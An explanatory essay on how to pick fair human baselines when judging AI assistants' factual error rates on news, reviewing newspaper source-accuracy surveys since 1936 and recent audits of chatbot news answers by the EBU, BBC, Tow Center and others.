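# Choosing fair human baselines when judging AI factual error rates

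## Why an AI error rate needs a human figure beside it

An AI error rate is the share of an AI system's answers, or of the statements in them, that are wrong. Broadcasters and universities now publish such rates for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language and often search the web to do so. A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers compare with the AI system's. Two of the larger audits of AI and news give an error rate but no human baseline, so readers have to guess whether the rate is bad, normal or fairly good.

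In July 2026, the economist Robin Hanson quoted a WIRED article's figure that AI search tools get more than 60% of answers wrong, and the futures researcher Anders Sandberg asked how humans do on the same task. The figure comes from the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave excerpts from news articles to eight AI search tools, but not to any people, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

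So Sandberg's question has no measured answer, and any guess depends heavily on what the people are allowed to use. The researchers picked excerpts that Google would trace to the original article within its first three results, and they describe the task as "easily accomplished via a traditional search engine". A person with a browser would probably get most of the 200 excerpts right, while a person working from memory would get almost none. Humans could therefore come out far ahead of the AI tools or far behind them on the same excerpts.

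Where somebody has collected the human figure, it can change how the AI figure reads. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes a preliminary study of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. An early 2025 version agreed with human fact-checkers on roughly 55% of the claims that users asked it to verify. Alone, that looks dismal. But human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. If the claims were of similar difficulty, Grok fell about nine points short of what one professional manages against another, and a good part of the remaining disagreement comes from the claims themselves. (Agreement is also a weaker thing than accuracy, since two fact-checkers can share a mistake.)

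About 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*. Anyone deciding whether to join them is choosing between chatbots and human-written news, and can't compare the two with an error rate for chatbots alone.

Some questions don't need a human figure. When the BBC wanted to know whether assistants had improved since its first audit, that audit was the right comparison. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. Nothing in this rule is specific to chemistry or biology, so it would also suit audits of news answers.

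### Two figures that seem to match

A human figure that appears comparable to AI error rates is easy to find, and taken at face value, it suggests that newspapers err more often than chatbots. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In a 2005 study by the journalism scholar Scott Maier, people named in US newspaper stories reported an error in 61% of the stories. Jonathan Stray reviews that study along with its predecessors back to 1936.

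These two figures don't show whether AI is better or worse than newspapers. Maier's newspapers were doing original reporting on local events, while the assistants answered questions such as "Who is the Pope?" largely from text that reporters had already written. Maier's judges had a personal stake in the stories they judged. The EBU's judges were journalists at broadcasters whose work the assistants draw on, and they knew that every answer came from an AI system. The 45% excludes anything the judges thought minor, while the 61% includes misspellings. The largest component of the 45% is sourcing (31% of answers had a significant sourcing issue), which includes answers that cite no source at all. Nobody checked the newspaper stories for that. The studies are also twenty years apart, and the assistants were the free versions of May and June 2025, which their makers have since updated.

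Choosing different figures from the same two studies does not rescue the comparison. It mostly shows how much depends on the label.

| AI answers (EBU) | US newspaper stories (Maier) | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 45% with a significant issue of any kind | 61% with a factual or subjective error | AI better |
| 81% with an issue of any kind, minor ones included | 61% with a factual or subjective error | AI worse |
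| 48% with a factual inaccuracy, minor ones included | 48% with a factual error | Level |

The AI figure in the last row, 1,304 of 2,709 answers, is the sum of the EBU's published counts for its question on factual accuracy. The newspaper figure appears in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), which reuses Maier's American data. Of the three comparisons, this one pairs the most similar measures, but the match between the two figures is still close to a coincidence because they cover different errors. Misquotation was the most common factual error in the American newspapers, at 21% of stories, while the EBU assessed direct quotes under a separate question that is not included in the 1,304.

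Figures can also lose their definitions when the press reports them. The trade site Journalism.co.uk headed its news item on the EBU audit *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, although an answer with a missing link and no false statement could count towards that half. Two decades earlier, Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) gave Maier's 61% as the share of newspaper reports with "factual inaccuracies". Porlezza and Russ-Mohl point out that the figure reaches 61% only when subjective errors are included. A reader comparing the two press reports would think that both studies had counted the same thing.

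### The basic terms

An error rate is a fraction: errors, or items containing an error, divided by the number of units checked. The unit may be a story, an answer or a single statement, and a change of unit moves the rate even though nobody has become more or less accurate. Take a news story with twenty checkable statements, one of them wrong. Counted by story the error rate is 100%, and counted by statement it is 5%. More generally, if every statement has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, then a text of n statements contains at least one error with probability

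1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each statement has a 3% chance of being wrong, a chatbot answer of five statements has about a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and a newspaper story of twenty has about a 46% chance. Real errors tend to cluster in the same texts, so both figures are probably too high, but the story would still be more likely to contain an error, only because it is longer.

A factual error is a checkable statement that is wrong, such as a name, number, date or quotation. ChatGPT made one when it told a BBC tester that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe". Seven was the number for the UK alone, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). A subjective error is a statement or omission that someone judges misleading even though the facts given are correct. For example, a story might correctly report that a councillor voted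 against the school budget but leave out that she did so because she wanted a larger one. Such complaints are common. In the American data, people named in the stories thought essential information was missing from 28% of them.

A text is faithful if it says only what its source document supports, and factual if it is true, whatever the source says. When a Canadian tester asked Copilot what NATO does, it replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. Copilot had accurately cited a 2023 news story, but Sweden joined in 2024 and brought the number to 32, so the answer was faithful but false. If Copilot had been summarising that 2023 story and had written "32", the summary would have been true but unfaithful. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death while citing a source that had the right answer, so its answer was neither faithful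 nor factual.

Severity is how much an error matters, on a stated scale. Maier asked people to rate each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). Misspellings averaged 1.9 and wrong addresses 3.3, which seems about right, since a wrong address can send readers to the wrong building. The EBU used a coarser scale. Its journalists marked a factual inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and otherwise recorded only "some issues".

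A human baseline can come from any source, including an older study of other people under other conditions, such as Maier's finding that 48% of newspaper stories contained a factual error. The term "human arm" is narrower and means the part of a study in which people do the same task as the AI under stated conditions. The EBU study would have had a human arm if thirty reporters had answered its thirty questions, with web access and a time limit, and the EBU had mixed their answers with the chatbots' before the journalists rated them. Human arms cost more than borrowed baselines, which probably helps explain why borrowed ones appear so often in argument.

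### Six decisions, in order

Choosing a fair human figure to set beside an AI error rate requires six decisions. Their order matters because each decision narrows the options for later ones.

1. Whose work to compare the AI with. The candidates include a staff reporter with an editor behind her, a freelancer with one hour, and the ordinary person who would otherwise have typed the question into a search engine. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to be specific about which human population serves as the reference. Until somebody names the people, "more accurate than humans" has no definite meaning.

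2. What unit to count. This follows from the first choice, since a reporter's usual product is a story and an assistant's is a short answer. Either both sides produce texts of the same kind and length, or the study counts by statement.

3. Which errors to count. Factual errors only, or subjective ones too? Does a missing link count, and if so, does it count against the humans as well? For a summary of a given document the natural test is faithfulness, and for an answer about today's news it is factuality. The study also needs a severity threshold, and the threshold has to be the same for both sides.

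4. Who judges, and against what evidence. The errors chosen in the previous step largely decide this. A woman quoted in a story knows how to spell her name and has a fair idea of what she said. Whether the story was sensationalised is another matter: Porlezza and colleagues review earlier research in which sources and reporters often disagreed about what counts as an error at all. Ideally the judges do not know which texts came from an AI system.

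5. What test to set. Both sides need the same questions on the same day, with the same access to sources. Difficulty matters here as much as fairness, because a hard test and an easy one can give wildly different rates for similar products. The AI search tools in the CJR test got more than 60% of queries wrong. The startup Oumi, as TechSpot reported, checked the AI summaries above Google's search results against a standard set of factual questions and found 91% of them accurate by February 2026. (Google called that test flawed.) The tools and dates differ, but so do the tasks, and a human figure from one of these tests would be no use beside an AI figure from the other.

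6. What standard to apply to the result. The obvious candidate is parity, on which an AI system is acceptable if it errs no more than the human baseline. One can argue for something stricter or looser, but whoever runs the study should fix the standard before seeing the results, or the temptation to pick a flattering one will be strong. The EBU left this decision open. Its audit concedes that "all media organizations make occasional errors of the type investigated here", puts no number on "occasional", and says that the question of what level of performance is "good enough" will become more pressing if assistants keep improving.

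## How newspaper accuracy has been measured since 1936

Nearly everything researchers know about how often newspapers get things wrong comes from asking the people in the stories. Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota was the first to try this. He clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies, mailed them to people named in them and asked what was wrong. According to Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, he wanted evidence to set against the common complaint that "the newspaper is always wrong". The people who replied found errors in 46% of the stories.

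Charnley published that figure in 1936, and researchers have used his method, the source survey, ever since. Their results are therefore roughly comparable with each other, and they are the obvious figures to use when comparing AI with human journalists.

### How a source survey works

Scott Maier's survey of American dailies, which he published in 2005, is the largest, and Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) describes how he ran it.

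The researchers first clipped every locally produced, bylined story from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400, skipping sports, columns, reviews and editorials. Taking every eligible story in turn prevents anyone from picking stories that look shaky. Using only local stories keeps out news agency copy, whose errors are often not the paper's own. The quota of 400 seems to have applied to each market rather than each paper. That would explain why Maier had 4,800 stories from fourteen papers, two of them in Detroit and two in Philadelphia, rather than 5,600.

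For each story, the researchers chose as their source the first person in the article who had first-hand knowledge of the event, as a witness or a participant. This rule leaves little to the researchers' discretion, but it means that one person checks the whole story and can vouch only for the parts she knows about. A fire chief, for example, can say whether the paper quoted him correctly but may not know the age of the building's owner, in which case an error in the age goes uncounted.

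The researchers then found the addresses through web searches, telephone calls and emails. They mailed nothing until they had collected all 400 stories, because reporters who heard that someone was checking their work might have become more careful.

Each source received a four-page questionnaire with a checklist of errors. The factual part of such checklists goes back to Charnley and covers misquotations, misspellings and wrong names, ages, titles, addresses, times, dates and other numbers. The subjective part goes back to Fred Berry, who first counted subjective errors separately in 1967. Sources ticked whatever applied and rated the severity of each error. A checklist probably turns up more errors than an open question would, because it reminds people of things, such as the headline, that they might not have thought to complain about.

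Maier's team sent a reminder postcard and repeat questionnaires to people who didn't answer, and 3,287 of the 4,800 replied. In Switzerland and Italy, Porlezza and colleagues had time for only one reminder. They also surveyed no source more than once, so that someone quoted in many stories would not be counted repeatedly.

The tally is simple. A story is in error if its source reported at least one error in it. Maier took the sources at their word, although reporters often dispute such claims. (The main alternative, record comparison, works only for statements that have an official record to check against.)

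### Results from ten surveys

The San Jose figures below come from Tillinghast's *Newspaper Errors* (1982). Most of the other American figures come from a table by Maier that Stray reproduces. The years are publication years.

| Year | Study | Newspapers | Stories returned | Stories in error | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Charnley | 3 Minneapolis dailies | 591 of 1,000 | 46% | 0.77 |
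| 1965 | Brown | 42 Oklahoma weeklies | 143 of 200 | 41% | 0.86 |
| 1967 | Berry | 3 San Francisco Bay Area dailies | 270 | 54% | 1.52 |
| 1970 | Blankenburg | 2 West Coast dailies | 332 | 60% | 1.17 |
| 1977 | Marshall | 2 Tucson papers | 267 | 52% | 1.12 |
| 1982 | Tillinghast | 2 San Jose dailies | 270 of about 500 | 47% | 0.91 |
| 2002 | Maier | Raleigh *News & Observer* | 286 | 55% | 1.13 |
| 2005 | Maier | 14 US dailies | 3,287 of 4,800 | 61% (48% factual) | 1.36 |
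| 2012 | Porlezza and colleagues | 5 Swiss dailies | 504 of 1,000 | 60% factual | – |
| 2012 | Porlezza and colleagues | 5 Italian dailies | 154 of 1,000 | 52% factual | – |

The errors-per-story column is the less reliable of the two. Porlezza and colleagues broke down Maier's data by type of error, and their percentages added up to about 1.7 errors per story, well above the 1.36 in Maier's table. The two analyses probably counted errors differently.

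The safest reading of the surveys is that sources have found something wrong in roughly half of local newspaper stories for as long as anyone has asked them, with no clear trend. *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* concluded in 2006 that newspapers had got worse, and Farhi (2012), in *Mistaken Nation*, wrote that errors were at their highest level in 70 years of research. The rise from Charnley's 46% to Maier's 61% doesn't support this very well. Blankenburg had already found 60% in the late 1960s, and Maier's respondents could report more kinds of error, because Charnley worked three decades before Berry's checklist of subjective errors. Maier's rate for factual errors was 48%, which looks like no change from Charnley's 46%. That comparison is also imperfect, because the errors that Charnley's sources reported most often concerned "meaning", which sounds more subjective than factual.

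Tillinghast's survey also suggests that error rates depend more on the kind of story than on the decade. In the summer of 1980, at two papers that shared a newsroom, sources found errors in nearly 63% of general interest stories, 58% of stories about government, 40% of police and court stories and 32% of specialty stories, most of which were about education and transport. That range is wider than the range between the lowest and highest overall error rates found by surveys in seventy years. The order of the topics also varies between studies. Earlier researchers had found that specialised stories, such as those on science, were the least accurate, with between two and six errors each. A human baseline drawn from court reports would therefore be a poor match for an AI system's answers about physics.

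Sources also found errors more often in longer stories, in 63% of the San Jose items longer than twenty column inches compared with 40% of those shorter than ten. If errors fell independently on each statement, doubling the length of a story would raise its chance of containing an error from 40% to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The longer items were on average more than twice as long as the shorter ones, so the observed rise is somewhat smaller than independence predicts, as one would expect if errors cluster in the same stories.

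Maier's data also suggest that reported errors cluster in certain stories. Sources found factual errors in 48.2% of the American stories, subjective errors in 46.5%, and at least one of the two in 61%. So about 34% of stories had both (48.2 + 46.5 − 61). If the two kinds of error were unrelated, only about 22% would have had both. Either some stories were worse overall or some sources were harder to please, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

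Error rates were fairly similar across newspapers. Factual error rates ranged from 42% to 57% across the fourteen American newspapers Maier studied and from 57% to 63% across the five Swiss ones. The American newspapers averaged about 235 replies each, which gives each rate a sampling margin of about six percentage points either way, so part of the spread among them is due to chance.

### Misquoting the 61%

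Summaries of Maier's study have misreported its findings. A Neue Zürcher Zeitung article, which the European Journalism Observatory carries in English, presented the 61% as the factual error rate, overstating that rate by thirteen percentage points, or more than a quarter. The mistake is easy to make because the study's headline finding was that sources found more than 60% of stories "in error", and most people take "error" to mean a wrong fact.

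Writers have also misreported the sample. In a feature on journalists' mistakes, *Washington Post* reporter Farhi described "some 4,800 sources cited in 400 stories", which would be twelve sources per story. The News Literacy Project's *Did You Know?* refers to an audit of 122 newspapers. Stray first gives the finding as errors in 59% of 4,800 stories, though he correctly reports the 61% and 48% further down. The 59% comes from Maier and Philip Meyer's analysis of 22 newspapers, as Maier explains in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. The 4,800 is the number of stories sent to sources, who returned only 3,287.

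Specialists also make mistakes when comparing error rates. A table of past studies in Porlezza's encyclopedia article lists Maier's American figure of 61%, which includes subjective errors, a few rows above a Swiss figure of 60%, which doesn't. This makes American and Swiss papers look equally accurate, but on factual errors alone the figures are 48% for the American papers and 60% for the Swiss, as Porlezza states correctly in the text just before the table.

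The same table includes a 2009 Irish study with 54 stories and an error rate of 54%. In their earlier paper, Porlezza and colleagues explain that this figure came from a fact-check in which the Irish researchers found 25 of 54 newspaper items free of error. The fact-check was separate from the study's source survey, which had 134 respondents. This row is therefore based on a different method from the others, but is not labelled as such.

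Anyone comparing Maier's results with an AI error rate could say that, of the local stories that sources returned, the sources thought 48% contained a factual error and 61% contained either a factual or a subjective error. This wording is clumsy, but most shorter versions have been inaccurate.

### What kinds of error, and how bad

These are the most common complaints in the American and Swiss surveys, with the share of stories each affected and its mean severity on a scale from 1 to 7.

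| Error | US stories | US severity | Swiss stories | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 3.0 | 34.5% | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 2.9 | 28.0% | 2.6 |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 3.0 | 26.5% | 2.5 |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 3.2 | 21.0% | 2.7 |
| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 3.1 | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | 2.8 | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Numbers misleading | 12.7% | 3.1 | 14.3% | 2.7 |
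| Story understated | 10.6% | 2.9 | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 1.9 | 12.9% | 1.7 |
| Job title wrong | 8.5% | 2.6 | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 3.1 | 8.0% | 3.6 |

Errors that a fact-checker could catch with a quick lookup are rare. Wrong times, dates, locations, addresses and ages each turned up in fewer than 3% of American newspaper stories. Most of the common complaints are about what somebody said and how the paper presented it.

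This matters for the factual rate of 48%, because misquotations and wrong headlines are the two most common "factual" errors, and Blankenburg noted that neither fits well into the factual or the subjective class. Tillinghast examined the misquotations his sources reported, found that most of the specific claims were matters of judgment, and reclassified all misquotations as subjective. If Maier had done the same, his factual rate would have been between 27% and 48%, depending on how many of the stories with misquotations also had another factual error. That range can't be narrowed using his published percentages.

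Subjective errors made up 63% of the 246 mistakes that Tillinghast's sources reported, after misquotations were reclassified. Omissions were the largest group, at 19%. Wrong numbers made up 5% of all the mistakes and misspelled names 4%.

On average, sources did not consider the errors serious. On a scale whose midpoint is 4, the mean severity of factual errors was 2.8 in the United States, 2.7 in Italy and 2.5 in Switzerland. Porlezza told Poynter (2012) that the Swiss average meant that people rated the errors "quite severe", which is hard to reconcile with a score below the midpoint. In the Irish survey, only 3.4% of the responding sources rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. An average can hide a few very serious errors among many minor ones, and for some purposes it is more useful to count the very serious errors.

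Even minor errors were associated with lower trust. Maier and Porlezza's team asked each source how fair, accurate, unbiased, trustworthy, non-sensational and factual the newspaper was, and combined the answers into a credibility score. They also measured the credibility of the story itself. In the American data, the number of errors a source reported had a correlation of −0.58 with the story's credibility and −0.33 with the newspaper's, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring these correlations shows that errors and credibility shared about a third of their variation for the story and a tenth for the newspaper. The Swiss correlations were weaker, at −0.31 for the story and −0.24 for the newspaper.

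These correlations are weak evidence that inaccuracy has a "corrosive effect" on credibility, as Porlezza and colleagues describe it, though the claim may well be true. The same person reported the errors and rated the newspaper, on a score that includes "accurate" and "factual". Somebody who already disliked the paper would probably find more wrong with the story. The pattern is also reversed between countries. Swiss sources reported factual errors most often, yet they gave their papers a credibility score of 5.5 out of 7, against 5.1 in the United States, and 56% of them were eager to act as a source in future, against 36% of the Americans.

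### The sources who never replied

Maier's 68.5% response rate is good for a postal survey, but it leaves 1,513 stories with no accuracy data. The published error rates apply to the full sample only if those stories were like the rest.

We can bound the error rate without assuming anything about the stories whose sources didn't reply. Suppose a share r of the sources replied and found errors in a share e of their stories. The error rate over the whole sample is then between r × e, if none of the missing stories contained an error, and r × e + (1 − r), if all of them did. For Maier's 61%, the lower bound is 0.685 × 0.61, or about 42%, and adding the missing 31.5% gives an upper bound of about 73%.

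| Survey | Share who replied | Reported error rate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, any error | 68.5% | 61% | 42% | 73% |
| US, factual | 68.5% | 48% | 33% | 65% |
| Charnley, 1936 | 59.1% | 46% | 27% | 68% |
| Switzerland, factual | 50.4% | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Italy, factual | 15.4% | 52% | 8% | 93% |

These bounds show only the possible effect of non-response. They exclude sampling error and uncertainty about the sources' judgment. The usual 95% sampling margin on Maier's factual error rate is less than two percentage points either way, so a reader who looked only at that margin would think the figure far more certain than it is.

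The 1,513 missing stories are very unlikely to have been all error-free or all wrong. Under more reasonable assumptions, the overall factual error rate would be about 41% if the missing stories had factual errors half as often as the others, and about 56% if they had them one and a half times as often. "About half" is therefore a fair estimate even if the missing stories differed considerably from the rest, but "48%" is more precise than the data allow.

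The direction of the bias is hard to guess. People with a grievance have a reason to fill in a questionnaire, which would push the published error rate up. But some of Maier's sources felt that complaining to a newspaper was futile, and people who feel that way may also ignore a survey about newspapers, which would push the rate down.

The Swiss comparison is more fragile. The twelve-point gap between Swiss and American papers is statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for random sampling error. The gap would disappear if the Swiss sources who didn't reply would have reported factual errors in 36% of their stories instead of 60%, and the American sources who didn't reply were like those who did. Porlezza and colleagues warn against concluding that Swiss papers are less accurate, partly because Swiss sources may be stricter.

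The Italian range of 8% to 93% provides almost no information. The team calls the Italian results exploratory, but even that overstates their reliability. Only 5% of the sources from one Sicilian paper replied, and the team replaced a second southern paper in the sample with a northern one. The 52% figure should therefore not serve as a baseline.

### Old, local and in print

Maier's data are also more than twenty years old. Farhi reports that the researchers collected them in 2002 and 2003 and had not returned to the subject by 2012. Maier told Farhi it was "not surprising" to see more errors when reporters were tweeting, blogging and shooting video on top of their old jobs. He was well placed to make that guess, and it is plausible, but he had no new measurements.

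The fourteen papers ranged from the *Aberdeen American News* to the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. None was a national paper such as the *New York Times*, and none of the stories came from a news agency. But national papers and agencies are among the most likely sources of an AI assistant's facts about a war or an election. The source surveys in the table therefore don't provide a baseline for readers who would otherwise have gone to a national paper or agency.

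Television has had much less attention. In NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen*, researchers from Kent State University taped newscasts on five stations in Cleveland, picked 100 people who had appeared in them and sent each a video of the story. Of the 85 who answered, 18% said the introduction was inaccurate, 12% reported a miscellaneous factual error and 6% said the station got their job title wrong. Problems with names and times were rarer. NewsLab doesn't report how many stories had at least one factual error. Its percentages imply a share between 18% and 42%, not counting the 41% who complained that their interview was incomplete.

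Even the top of that range is below the newspapers' 48%. This doesn't establish that television is more accurate, because a television story usually has far fewer words and someone who speaks on camera is hard to misquote. The Cleveland sources reported subjective errors much as newspaper sources did, with 34% saying that important information was missing. They also rated wrong job titles at 5.4 out of 7 for severity, far higher than any rating in the newspaper surveys, but that figure comes from only five people (6% of 85).

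Online news is a bigger gap in this research. Maier's article in Nieman Reports cites John Russial's survey of 155 American newspapers, which found that only half of the newsrooms always copyedited the stories they posted online. Less editing probably means more errors, though websites can fix a mistake in minutes. Researchers surveying sources about online stories would have to decide which version of a story to send them.

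More recent research has mostly measured things other than error rates. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025, and 51% said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true when they get news. This finding is about readers' confidence and is compatible with almost any error rate. *Just how accurate are American news media* examines the accuracy of coverage of federal spending on defense, welfare and health. That can show whether an outlet gives its audience the right idea of what the government is doing, which is arguably more important than whether it spells names correctly, but it doesn't show what share of stories contain an error.

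*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) comes closer to Charnley's subject. It categorizes errors that newspapers admitted in published corrections, to test whether language models could detect errors of the same kinds. It treats corrected errors as representative of the factual errors that people make. This is doubtful, since Maier found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources reported factual errors, and editors may find a wrong date easier to admit than a distorted quote. A collection of corrections also can't show how often journalists make each kind of mistake, because it doesn't include the total number of stories or claims published.

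*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a manual review of 200 newspaper articles for factual inaccuracies. A detector had classed 100 of them as AI-generated and 100 as human-written. A strength of this design is that both kinds of article went through the same check. But a sample of 100 articles can only give an error rate to within about ten percentage points either way, and a reviewer who wasn't at the interview is unlikely to catch a misquotation, the most common factual error in Maier's survey.

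The study's title also points to a difficulty in repeating Maier's survey now. If AI use in newspapers is widespread and rarely disclosed, a fresh sample of bylined stories would contain an unknown share of machine-written text, and its error rate would no longer be a purely human baseline. Maier could assume that people had written the stories he clipped in 2002, but researchers today would have to establish whether a person or AI wrote each story before sending any questionnaires.

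## What audits of AI news answers have measured

Researchers who audit AI news answers have no shared method like the source survey. Each team chooses its own questions, chatbots and definition of failure, and the failure rates published since 2025 range from under 5% to 90%. Most of this spread comes from differences between the tests, though chatbots also differ and companies replace them every few months. Grok, for example, ranked second of six models in one 2026 audit and last of four chatbots in another.

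### Thirty ordinary questions, marked by journalists

The EBU's October 2025 audit is fairly close to ordinary use. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The organisers picked topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty, and included no trick questions. Because they had to settle the list well in advance, it probably contains few breaking stories, which assistants tend to handle badly.

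The set-up was less ordinary in two ways. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material ("Use NPR sources where possible"). Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites also lifted the blocks while they collected the answers, which should have helped the assistants.

A group of 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, direct quotes, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. Copilot, for example, lost marks for presenting opinion as fact when it told Czech Radio that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with a politician.

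Project staff rechecked every rating of "significant". The EBU describes no recheck of answers that passed, so the rechecking probably removed more false alarms than it added missed errors. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

These are the shares of answers with a significant issue. The last column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote.

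| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Context | Direct quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

The assistants barely differed in accuracy. The share of answers with a significant accuracy problem, including problems with quotes, ranged from 18% to 22% across assistants and was 20% overall. In a typical case, Gemini told the BBC that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the new law banned selling and supplying them.

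Gemini's sourcing accounts for a good part of the headline figure. The other three assistants average about 34%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim, such as "according to RTVE", that was wrong or that nobody could verify. No other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the prefix's instruction to use the broadcaster's material. If so, people who ask questions without the prefix would see this fault less often. The prefix is a weaker explanation for the 42% of Gemini's answers that linked to no specific source.

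The choice of questions also mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" A different set of thirty questions could easily have changed the overall rate by ten percentage points.

At the time, ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Free users of Copilot and Perplexity could not choose a model. By the time the EBU published its results, OpenAI had moved free users to a basic version of GPT-5.

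The BBC could also compare its results with those of its first audit, which used answers collected in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is larger than the sampling margin on the difference, about eight points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin and could be chance.

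Two other changes between the rounds complicate the comparison. The second round used free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity instead of paid or business ones, which should have made the results worse. But the second round's questions were less topical, which probably made them easier. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

### Questions with one right answer

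An auditor can avoid many judgement calls by asking for details that an article either contains or doesn't. The Tow Center and a group at Stanford both did this and got very different results.

For the Tow Center's excerpt test, which CJR published in March 2025, researchers took ten random articles from each of 20 publishers and ran 1,600 queries across eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok-2 and a beta version of Grok-3. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search answered all 200 of its queries and got 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong, while Perplexity had the lowest failure rate of the eight, at 37%. The premium chatbots gave more answers that were confidently wrong than the free ones did.

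Some of the 20 publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so tools that respected those blocks were at a disadvantage. The EBU's broadcasters, by contrast, had removed their blocks.

The Tow test also allows a comparison between AI tools and Google, but the comparison favors Google. The researchers used only excerpts that Google could trace, so its success rate was 100% by construction. This left out any excerpts that an AI tool might have traced when Google could not.

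In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with web search on news that was usually less than a day old. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services (US & Canada, Arabic, French for Africa, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each with five options. Each model answered all 2,100 questions, and software scored the models' choices.

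| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (an older, smaller model) | 69.0% |

The average error rate was about 12%, a fifth of the Tow Center's figure. (The top-scoring model had also written the exam. Suzgun and colleagues took some precautions and advise against reading much into gaps of a point or so at the top.)

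The five options made the questions much easier. With web search off, models picked the right answer 51% to 61% of the time, even though the events happened after their training ended. Random guessing would give 20%. A person who had not read the news could presumably also rule out some options.

The 12% also includes errors other than false statements. In 137 of the 1,497 classified errors, the model had found the right information but gave its answer in a form that the software could not score. In another 490, the model had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article said 7%, while a model that had found an English-language industry site answered 10%. The answer was marked wrong because the BBC article was the answer key, but the two figures may measure different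 things. If BBC articles contain errors at anything like the rate that sources report for newspapers, some of the answer key is wrong too.

Mismatches like this are part of why every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five services. Across all languages, over 70% of errors arose because the model found nothing useful or found the wrong source, and models that found the right source almost always answered correctly.

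### Elections, propaganda and repeated questions

The 90% figure comes from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026. Forum AI, an evaluation company, put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare and consumer matters to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. AI judges marked the 12,542 answers, although the company describes the answers as "expert-judged". It had adjusted the AI judges beforehand until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

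The failure rate covers only answers about the US midterm elections, and an answer could fail for a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Another 54% of the answers, or three in every five failures, failed even though the judges found no factual error in them.

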